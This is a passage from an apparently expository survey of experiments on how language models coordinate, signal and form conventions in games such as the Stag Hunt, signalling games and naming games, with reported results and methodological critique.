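In a further replay, the researchers tested whether the partner's previous action changed the effect of a message. They set the partner's last action to either A or B, then inserted one of two sentences, stating that the partner intended either to pursue "the mutually beneficial outcome" or to put its own score first.

After the partner had played A, the cooperative action, the selfish sentence produced more expected switching than the friendly one, by 40 points in Falcon, 20 in Granite, 12 in Gemma and 3 in Qwen. After the partner had played B, the friendly sentence produced more expected switching, by 24 points in Gemma, 13 in Granite, 4 in Qwen and 1 in Falcon.

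Models therefore tended to play more steadily when the partner's message fitted its last action. This dependence on the last action was also clear in the Stag Hunt alone, though it was weakest in Qwen. These figures don't show which action the models moved towards, but they fit Mixtral's behaviour in the four-player game, where it discounted a promise of "stag" from a player who had just hunted hare.

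### From sentences to single words

In the earlier *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lorè and Heydari (2026) tested the same four models only in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They measured how closely the average cooperation rate followed a smooth curve over the ten rounds. That measure can miss players who alternate out of step, because their changes cancel out in the average.

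Lorè and Heydari also tried one-word messages. In pairs, single words worked much like sentences. They made play significantly steadier in 13 of 24 combinations of model and setting, compared with 17 for sentences. The researchers then placed 50 players in a network, where each player sent the same word to all its neighbours. One-word messages made play significantly less steady in three of 12 combinations of model and network, and significantly steadier in two, both with Falcon. Lorè and Heydari suggest that silence may be better than a single word in such networks. However, the significant differences were small, and the researchers ran only ten network simulations for each model.

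### Numbers in place of words

Experiments can also use random numbers to separate a message from its meaning. The first version of *When Numbers Start Talking*, from January 2026, reported results only for GPT-4o, and an expanded version added Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Two copies of a model again played four types of game. The prompt gave each player a cooperative or selfish personality, and neither player knew the other's.

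The players could exchange one of the following, or nothing at all:

- messages in plain English
- ten numbers that the prompt described as a message, with no explanation allowed
- ten numbers that the players wrote when told to produce a random sequence
- ten numbers from a computer's random-number generator

Each kind of number came in decimal and hexadecimal versions (hexadecimal uses the letters A to F as well as digits). When the players wrote their own messages, the second player read the first player's message before replying. Both then saw the whole exchange and chose between "OptionA" and "OptionB".

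This Stag Hunt is harder than the one with the small models. Two stag hunters get 4 points each, and two hare hunters get 2 each. If one player hunts stag and the other hunts hare, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Stag is worth choosing only if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to choose it.

Two cooperative players who could talk in English nearly always hunted stag. The next table gives individual stag choices in one-round games with at least one selfish player.

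| Model and pair | English messages | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one cooperative and one selfish | 35% | 52% in silence, 35% with decimal numbers as messages |
| Mistral Large, one cooperative and one selfish | 27% | About 50% in all other conditions |
| DeepSeek-V3, one cooperative and one selfish | 37% | More than 81% in all other conditions |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, both selfish | 4% | 59% with decimal numbers as messages |

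English lowered cooperation in all three kinds of mixed pair. Decimal numbers that the prompt presented as a message also lowered cooperation in GPT-4o, but random numbers did not. Seeing a string of numbers therefore wasn't enough to change GPT-4o's play in this game.

### When less cooperation is better coordination

A lower cooperation rate isn't necessarily a worse outcome. In the other conditions, Mistral followed its assigned personality almost exactly, so the cooperative player hunted stag while the selfish one hunted hare. This pattern gives a cooperation rate of 50%, but the players don't coordinate and the stag hunter gets nothing.

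If the selfish player still always hunted hare when the players could talk, a rate of 27% means that the cooperative player switched to hare in about 46% of games. In those games, both players got 2 points, for a total of 4 instead of 3. The message may have worked as a warning, helping the cooperative player avoid a pointless risk. GPT-4o's results could have the same explanation, but the published averages don't show which player changed.

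DeepSeek's pairs lost good outcomes. If more than 81% of silent choices were stag, both players must have hunted stag in at least 62% of games. When the stag rate was 37%, both players can have hunted stag in at most 37% of games.

The selfish players seem to have been open about their plans. In a published example from the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4o's selfish player recommends that both players defect, and then defects. A player following Aumann's reasoning would have hidden that plan. If selfish players were equally open in the Stag Hunt, a listener who believed them would have had good reason to choose hare.

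When players sent English messages or numbers, the prompts told each player to identify with its assigned character and added "Do not leave the character." The prompts for the other conditions didn't include this. Part of the drop in cooperation may therefore come from a stronger push to act selfishly rather than from what the messages conveyed.

### Ten rounds instead of one

Repetition changed some of these results and reversed one. In the tenth and last round of the Stag Hunt, GPT-4o's mixed pairs now cooperated more with English than in any other condition. Claude's selfish pairs hunted stag 50% of the time with English, up from 4% in a single round. DeepSeek's selfish pairs did so only 10% of the time with English.

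The published prompt, which is for the Prisoner's Dilemma, states that only the last round's result counts. All four games share the same basic template, so the first nine rounds of each were probably practice. If so, a player could try stag early without losing any points.

Claude's results give some support to the idea that any text can help. Across the repeated games, Claude cooperated more with any kind of message than without messages, and computer-generated random numbers tended to help more than English. The researchers tested one such comparison statistically. In Snowdrift, mixed pairs cooperated 33% of the time with computer-generated numbers and 8% with English or decimal numbers.

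But random text can also reduce cooperation. When two cooperative copies of Mistral played a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, computer-generated numbers lowered it from 95% to 59%, even though the numbers contained no information about either player.

### Which numbers the models chose

The models rarely used the full range of numbers. In one-round Stag Hunts with decimal messages, five numbers made up 77% to 98% of what each model sent. A third of GPT-4o's numbers were 4, the reward for hunting stag together.

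For both GPT-4o and Claude, the most common number in each game matched the payoff for mutual cooperation: 5 in Harmony, 3 in Snowdrift, 4 in the Stag Hunt and 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the payoff was a penalty of 1. Small numbers are common anyway, so a match across four games is stronger evidence than a match in one. The pattern was weaker in Mistral and DeepSeek, which mostly favoured 1 whatever the game.

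A string of 4s is thus the closest these players came to saying "stag", which made up 73% of the words in Madmoun and Lahlou's successful rounds. Both players can tell from the rules which outcome it points to. But "4" could mean "I will hunt stag", "let's both get 4" or "I want 4 points", and only the first states what the player intends to do. In the exchange of 4s and 3s described in the first section, GPT-4o's cooperative player then chose each action equally often.

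Repeated play strengthened these habits but did not make the messages more informative. In one ten-round game of Snowdrift, the cooperative player sent only 3s in seven rounds, cooperating in five of them and defecting in two. The hexadecimal messages were usually more varied, and GPT-4o's had little visible connection to the payoffs.

Some replies show that a model had processed the other's numbers. In one Prisoner's Dilemma game, the cooperative player sent the start of the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The selfish player continued the sequence and then defected.

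The researchers also tested more generally whether players' choices were related to the numbers they received. For each combination of model, game and pairing, they compared a player's action with the most common number in the message it had received. In one-round games, the relationship was significant in none of 53 combinations with computer-generated numbers, 21 of 60 with numbers sent as messages, and 23 of 57 with numbers that the models wrote for no stated purpose. Chance would produce about three significant results in each group.

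These counts may exaggerate the numbers' influence on the players because the test, as described, pools both players in each pair. Suppose a cooperative player always sends 4s and hunts stag, while a selfish partner always sends 3s and hunts hare. The player who receives 3s then always hunts stag, and the player who receives 4s always hunts hare, even if neither reads the messages. Computer-generated numbers can't create this false relationship because they don't depend on the players' personalities. As many as 32 of the combinations in each group were mixed pairs, enough to account for all the positive results. Testing the cooperative and selfish players separately would remove the problem.

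### Language and length

The language of a message can also matter when the game stays the same. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick play the Battle of the Sexes in English, Arabic and Vietnamese. If the players chose the same option, one got 10 points and the other got 7. Otherwise, both got nothing. As in the experiment with numbers, the prompts made each player cooperative or selfish.

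Talking mostly did not help the agents coordinate. Over ten rounds, silent GPT-4o pairs went from almost never matching to matching fairly often, while talking pairs improved only slightly and did worse overall. Llama's coordination improved a little without messages and declined slightly with them. In the 1989 experiment on the same kind of game, people coordinated somewhat better when both could announce a plan than when neither could.

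In Vietnamese, Llama's players earned at least as much with messages as without them, but in English and Arabic they often did slightly worse, especially in one-round games. Buscemi and colleagues ran each version only ten times and the results varied widely, so these differences are uncertain.

The Vietnamese word for "together", *cùng*, was among the words the models used most often in that language. It is a general cooperative word, but there is no evidence that it caused the better results. The word counts combine both models, and GPT-4o showed no similar benefit.

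The messages were much longer than one word, averaging about 200 to 700 characters. Llama usually wrote more when it knew how many rounds there would be, and GPT-4o usually wrote less. Length doesn't explain Llama's better results in Vietnamese. In one-round games, talk helped Llama less in English, even though its English messages were longer (about 417 characters, compared with 393 in Vietnamese). Buscemi and colleagues measured length but didn't control it, so a proper test of its effect would have players send the same proposal in shorter and longer forms.

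## Whether language models agree on what an arbitrary signal means

A string of 4s in a Stag Hunt matches the reward for hunting stag together. Hayler and colleagues tested a signal with no such link, the light from the first section. Alice can turn it on or leave it off to tell Bob whether she has seen a cat or a dog. They share a gain of 10 points if he guesses right and a loss of 10 if he guesses wrong.

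The full game also has safer options. Alice can remove the wall between her and Bob, which takes 5 points off their score but lets Bob see the animal, so the pair can be sure of ending with 5. She can also end the game at once for 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess for half a point.

Suppose Alice uses the light as a code, and let *p* be the chance that Bob reads it the way she means it. If he always guesses, signalling beats removing the wall only if

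10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) > 5, that is, *p* > 0.75.

Two strangers who each picked a code at random would agree half the time and average 0 points, so they should remove the wall.

In the cat and dog game, Alice uses the light to report a fact rather than an intention. She gains only if Bob is right, so he has no reason to doubt her honesty. Someone who hears "stag" has to work out both what the word means and whether the speaker will act on it. The cat and dog game tests only whether Bob can work out what the signal means, so distrust wouldn't explain a failure. Even if he succeeds, that wouldn't show that a light could get hunters to choose stag.

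### Two "natural" codes

The models were told in their prompts that they would play with independently developed partners and should aim for a high score with them. Pairs of different models still scored well below the safe 5 points.

In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, but it tried to avoid losing 5 points. It decided that an action usually goes with the first option, so "on" meant cat. GPT-5.2 called "light on = dog" the natural convention, reasoning that a light is a kind of active warning. GPT-5.2 didn't consider declining to guess.

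Some models didn't have a usable code. Hayler and colleagues put each model in the same position 100 times. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so the light carried no information. As Bob, Qwen3-Max-Thinking took "on" to mean cat, so two copies would win 10 points with every cat and lose 10 with every dog. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually played the safe strategy, removing the wall as Alice and declining to guess from the light as Bob.

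Changing the labels changed the models' choices, even though the payoffs stayed the same. When the signals were a red and a blue light, GPT models removed the wall more often, while the two cautious small models removed it less often. Translating the game into German made Qwen3-14B more likely to give up and take the 1 point.

Hayler and colleagues also had models write programs to play both roles. A program paired with itself averaged 9.75 points, but programs from different models averaged −0.5 when paired with each other. Many used alphabetical order, in which "cat" comes before "dog" and "off" before "on", or treated off and on as 0 and 1. But others matched cat with "on", and the programs disagreed about which order to use. (In German the animals swap places, because *Hund* comes before *Katze*.)

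Labels can also solve the problem. In a similar game, the first player holds card 1 or card 2 and can signal which by choosing action A or C. Both ways of matching actions to cards pay 10 points, and a safe option pays 8. The signals had no agreed meaning, but nearly all the programs matched A with 1 and C with 2, as the order of the labels suggested. Programs from different models averaged 9.5 points together.

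Models can also coordinate on a signal that visibly resembles what it refers to. In another game, one player hints at a target card in the other's hand by showing a card of their own. Four models, paired with one another, succeeded every time when the hint matched the target or shared a feature with it. They also succeeded every time when the hint shared no feature with the target and the guesser had to rule out the other cards, reasoning that the hinter would have shown a matching card for any of those. When they had to combine similarity with elimination, they succeeded 92% of the time.

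Adding a second cue can make coordination harder. In a game with several levers, matching on one lever earned 1.01 points, compared with 1 point for any other, but a big red arrow marked a different lever. Either cue would have been enough by itself. With both present, programs from different models often followed different cues and failed to match.

### Playing with a copy

A model that always picks the same code should be able to use it with a copy of itself. Gemini 3 Pro did, because it consistently used "on" for cat.

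Hayler and colleagues tested whether other models could do the same by telling them that their partner was an identical instance. As Alice, GPT-5.2 then removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw. The two cautious small models removed the wall about half the time when they saw a dog, down from over 95%. As Bob, they guessed more often instead of declining.

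Relying on a copy is reasonable if the copies agree more than 75% of the time. These models took the risk without a consistent code. A light that is always on gives Bob no better than an even chance of guessing right, so GPT-5.2 usually gave up a certain 5 points for a gamble worth about 0.

### More reasoning and newer models

More reasoning helped some models and hurt others. GPT-5 mini averaged 3.2 points with low reasoning effort and 0.9 with high. Hayler and colleagues found that longer reasoning made the smaller models more likely to invent a convention and assume their partner would follow it. But Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think played much worse with no reasoning at all.

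Newer and larger models became more cautious when they reasoned more, though by very different amounts. The table shows how often each model removed the wall.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2, although it is newer and generally more capable. Of Google's two models, the newer one removed the wall more often. Gemini 3 Pro relied on the light, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored exactly 5 in all 20 of its games as Alice, which is possible only if it removed the wall every time.

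These rates measure caution, not success. A model that always signals could score 10 with its copies if its code were consistent. Grok 4.5 apparently had no consistent code, since it averaged 0 over five games with itself.

### A shared written rule

Hayler and colleagues then gave all the models the same written advice, which they call a coordination-friendly definition. The advice was to avoid any action that relied on an arbitrary convention, and to check whether a different, equivalent convention would work just as well. It didn't mention cats, dogs or lights.

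With this advice, four models scored exactly 5 in every pairing, including with themselves. Without it, the pairings of different models averaged 2.9 points. Showing the models examples of good play in three other games worked much less well, and two of the 16 pairings still averaged −1. (Each pairing played only five games.)

The advice worked by getting the models to stop using the light, which also meant they never earned 10 points. This loses many points when players have time to learn a code. In a ten-round version of the game, Alice could use a square or a circle to tell Bob which of two levers was correct. Without the advice, two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 out of a possible 100 points, and two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With it, both pairs averaged 50, because Alice gave up points to reveal the answer in every round.

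Players who started with random codes and corrected any mismatch after the first round would average 90 points, earning 100 if their codes happened to match and 80 if not. Grok's higher score suggests that its copies often started with the same code. In a harder version, each of Alice's buttons showed Bob a shape that she couldn't see or predict, so a shared habit of matching labels couldn't help. Grok still averaged 82 and GPT-5.2 averaged 77. Pairs of copies can therefore learn a simple code within ten rounds.

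Hayler and colleagues also used a program to search for better advice. The resulting advice was to prefer actions that would make sense under several plausible interpretations. It was about two thirds shorter than the handwritten version and worked better for Grok 4.1 Fast across the set of games.

### What copies can do without a signal

A signal is useful only if players do better with it than without it. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how 13 models play without signals. Each model played single-round games with copies of itself, with no history, and was told nothing about the other players except that they were running the same model. The researchers rotated the labels so that a habit of picking the first option wouldn't be mistaken for coordination.

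They scored each result against the equilibrium with the lowest total payoff among those in which both players use the same strategy. If *N* is that total, *O* the highest possible total and *a* the total the players actually earned, the score is

(*a* − *N*) / (*O* − *N*)

when *a* is at least *N*. Totals below *N* get negative scores, down to −1 for the worst possible outcome. In the first section's two-player Stag Hunt, two hare hunters earn 6 points in total and two stag hunters earn 8, so an average total of 7 would score 0.5.

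The two strongest models did very well with a single partner. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored the maximum of 1 in five of the seven kinds of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four, including the Stag Hunt. Two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B, scored 0.7 to 0.9 in the Stag Hunt. A message between two copies of one of these models could therefore improve the result only a little.

Players that reason alike do worse when they need to choose different actions. Several of the smaller models scored below −0.5 in such games because their copies kept making the same choice. A signal could help more in these games by giving the copies different roles.

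Larger groups also did worse. The researchers tested only the 11 smaller models in games between two teams of two or three players, because the two strongest were too expensive to run. In a game that rewarded both teams for choosing actions in similar proportions, the best score was 0.13 with two actions, and every model scored below zero with three. The team game closest to a group Stag Hunt rewarded both teams only if enough players on each chose the required action. The 11 models scored between 0.06 and 0.59 in it with two actions, but between −0.02 and 0.24 with three.

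All the models knew they were playing copies of themselves, so the benchmark doesn't show how much knowing this helped. In the cat and dog game, the same knowledge made play worse. One difference is that a Stag Hunt has an outcome that is best for everyone, which gives the copies something to agree on, while in the cat and dog game neither meaning of the light is better than the other.

Groups of different models find it harder to coordinate without communicating, as the mixed groups in the one-word experiment did. Shared instructions can also help them. When Aharon and colleagues asked models to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans, a mixed set of models matched or outperformed people on both the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions. Asking for the option that would stand out most to people made little difference.

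### Names that spread through a population

Models can also build a convention by playing repeatedly, as the trained agents in an earlier section did, but without any change to their weights. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested this with groups of 24 copies of a model. In each interaction, two copies chosen at random each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't.

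Each prompt included the player's last five interactions and listed the letters in random order. The prompt didn't mention a larger group, and nothing rewarded agreement across the whole population. All four models tested still settled on a single shared letter, three of them by round 15. Groups of up to 200 players also reached agreement.

The letter is the choice itself, not a message about something else. The experiment shows that models can settle on an arbitrary option, but that is only part of what a signal before a Stag Hunt requires. Each population was also made up of copies of one model, so the results don't show whether different models would agree.

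Different runs settled on different letters. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, treat such variation as one mark of a norm, because it shows that the situation didn't fix the outcome. When players could choose from the whole alphabet, they always settled on A, which most of them preferred from the start. That result doesn't meet the test for a norm and is closer to a focal point.

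Some letters won more often than others even when the players had no initial preference. With only Q and M available, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in its first interaction, statistically no different from half, and 56% of the time by its third.

The bias came from how the model responded to its history. A player that chose M and then Q, and failed to match both times, went back to M 85% of the time, while one that chose Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. M therefore became more common as players accumulated mixed experiences. Testing a single copy with an empty history wouldn't have revealed this bias.

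Flint Ashery and colleagues also took populations that had settled on one letter and added players that always used the other. The share of added players needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter even without added players.

Agreement isn't guaranteed, however. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) describes simulations based on the recorded tendencies of four models. It uses the term "mixed-state pair" for two words when a population fails to settle on one of them within 100,000 rounds.

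### Whether the models already knew the answer

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, dispute that these conventions were spontaneous. The experiment is a version of the naming game, which researchers have studied for decades, so the models may have learned the known result in training and reproduced it.

To test this, Barrie and Törnberg showed 14 models the rules and asked what the game resembled, what to do after a match and how play would end up across the whole group. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer, but still many, predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg argue that disguising the labels wouldn't help, because a model could still recognise the game's structure. They suggest inventing a completely new game, which is difficult if it also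 has to be useful for understanding human behaviour.

They also object that the simulation has a built-in rule to keep the last matched name, which makes later matches on that name trivial. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that this rule is a standard part of the naming game. They say the puzzle is how pairs that agree on different names end up with the same one.

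They respond to the main objection by pointing out that every model they tested, when asked directly how many partners it had, gave the same answer five times out of five: one. A player who expects a single partner should stick with the first name that works. If everyone did that, different pairs would settle on different names and the population would never agree. The textbook answer for two players therefore doesn't explain the result for 24.

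Llama 3.1 repeated a name after a match 99.4% of the time and switched after a mismatch 97.3% of the time. If players with only two names to choose from always followed both rules, they would keep their names after a match and swap them after a mismatch. The number of players using each name would never change, so the population could not reach agreement unless everyone started with the same name. The agreement must therefore depend on occasional departures from these rules or on the players' longer memories.

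The reply also argues that a model reciting a known outcome wouldn't abandon an established convention, either under pressure from a small minority or without any pressure. These results are evidence against a fixed script, but they don't rule out some influence from training. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that contamination is a real problem for such experiments. In early tests of another well-known game, most models cited the existing literature as the basis for their choices.

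This dispute over where models' habits come from matters most for claims that models invent social behaviour the way people do. It matters less for coordination, because models that learned from textbooks to repeat what works can still use that habit to settle on a name, such as Q or M, that no textbook specifies.

### What a pair has to remember

A code for several facts is harder to build than a shared name, because the players have to agree on many meanings at once. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had two copies of GPT-5.4 mini play a larger version of Lewis's signalling game for 200 rounds. Each of the eight objects was red or blue, round or square, and large or small. In each round, both players saw four of the objects, and the sender indicated the target with a short string of letters. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

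Both players saw their last 20 rounds in the prompt and learned the correct answer after each round. The sender had instructions to always use the same code for the same object. The researchers varied what else the players could remember. The table shows how often the receiver was right in the last 50 rounds when 27 messages were available.

| Memory in addition to the last 20 rounds | Correct guesses |
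|---|---|
| Shared table of past successes, compiled by the program | 83% |
| None | 66% |
| Private notebook, rewritten every round | 65% |
| Private list of ten entries, edited one at a time | 53% |
| The same list plus a general note | 46% |

The shared table worked best because both players read the same record, so they hardly needed to form a code of their own. Players with the lists did worse than players with no extra memory because old and conflicting entries piled up. Players were supposed to use the general note for insights about the code, but they mostly filled it with reminders of their instructions.

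The private notebook helped more with other numbers of messages. With 25 messages, players with notebooks were right 87% of the time and those without 75%. With 64 messages, the figures were 76% and 58%. Players without notebooks did no better with 64 messages when they were shown the last 40 rounds instead of 20. In a single run, though, a pair with notebooks reached 94% when shown only the last ten rounds.

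Pairs had particular trouble when there were exactly as many messages as objects. With eight of each, both kinds of pair averaged 54%, and individual runs tended to go either fairly well or badly. A perfect code then has to use every message, and there are 40,320 ways to assign eight messages to eight objects. If a player mistakenly uses one message for two objects, the players can fix it only if both notice which message is free. With 25 messages, the sender has many unused ones to choose from.

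Players could do fairly well with an imperfect code because only four of the eight objects were in view. A message that meant both "small red circle" and "large blue square" caused no confusion if only one of them was in view. Most senders used six or fewer messages for the eight objects.

These figures come from one model, with three runs for most of the main comparisons and eight for the case with eight messages, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The notebooks also show that senders sometimes reassigned a message to a different object late in the game, so what the receiver had learned became misleading. In Skyrms's urn model, every success makes an established meaning harder to dislodge, but a language model that rewrites its notebook each round can discard a meaning that has worked many times.
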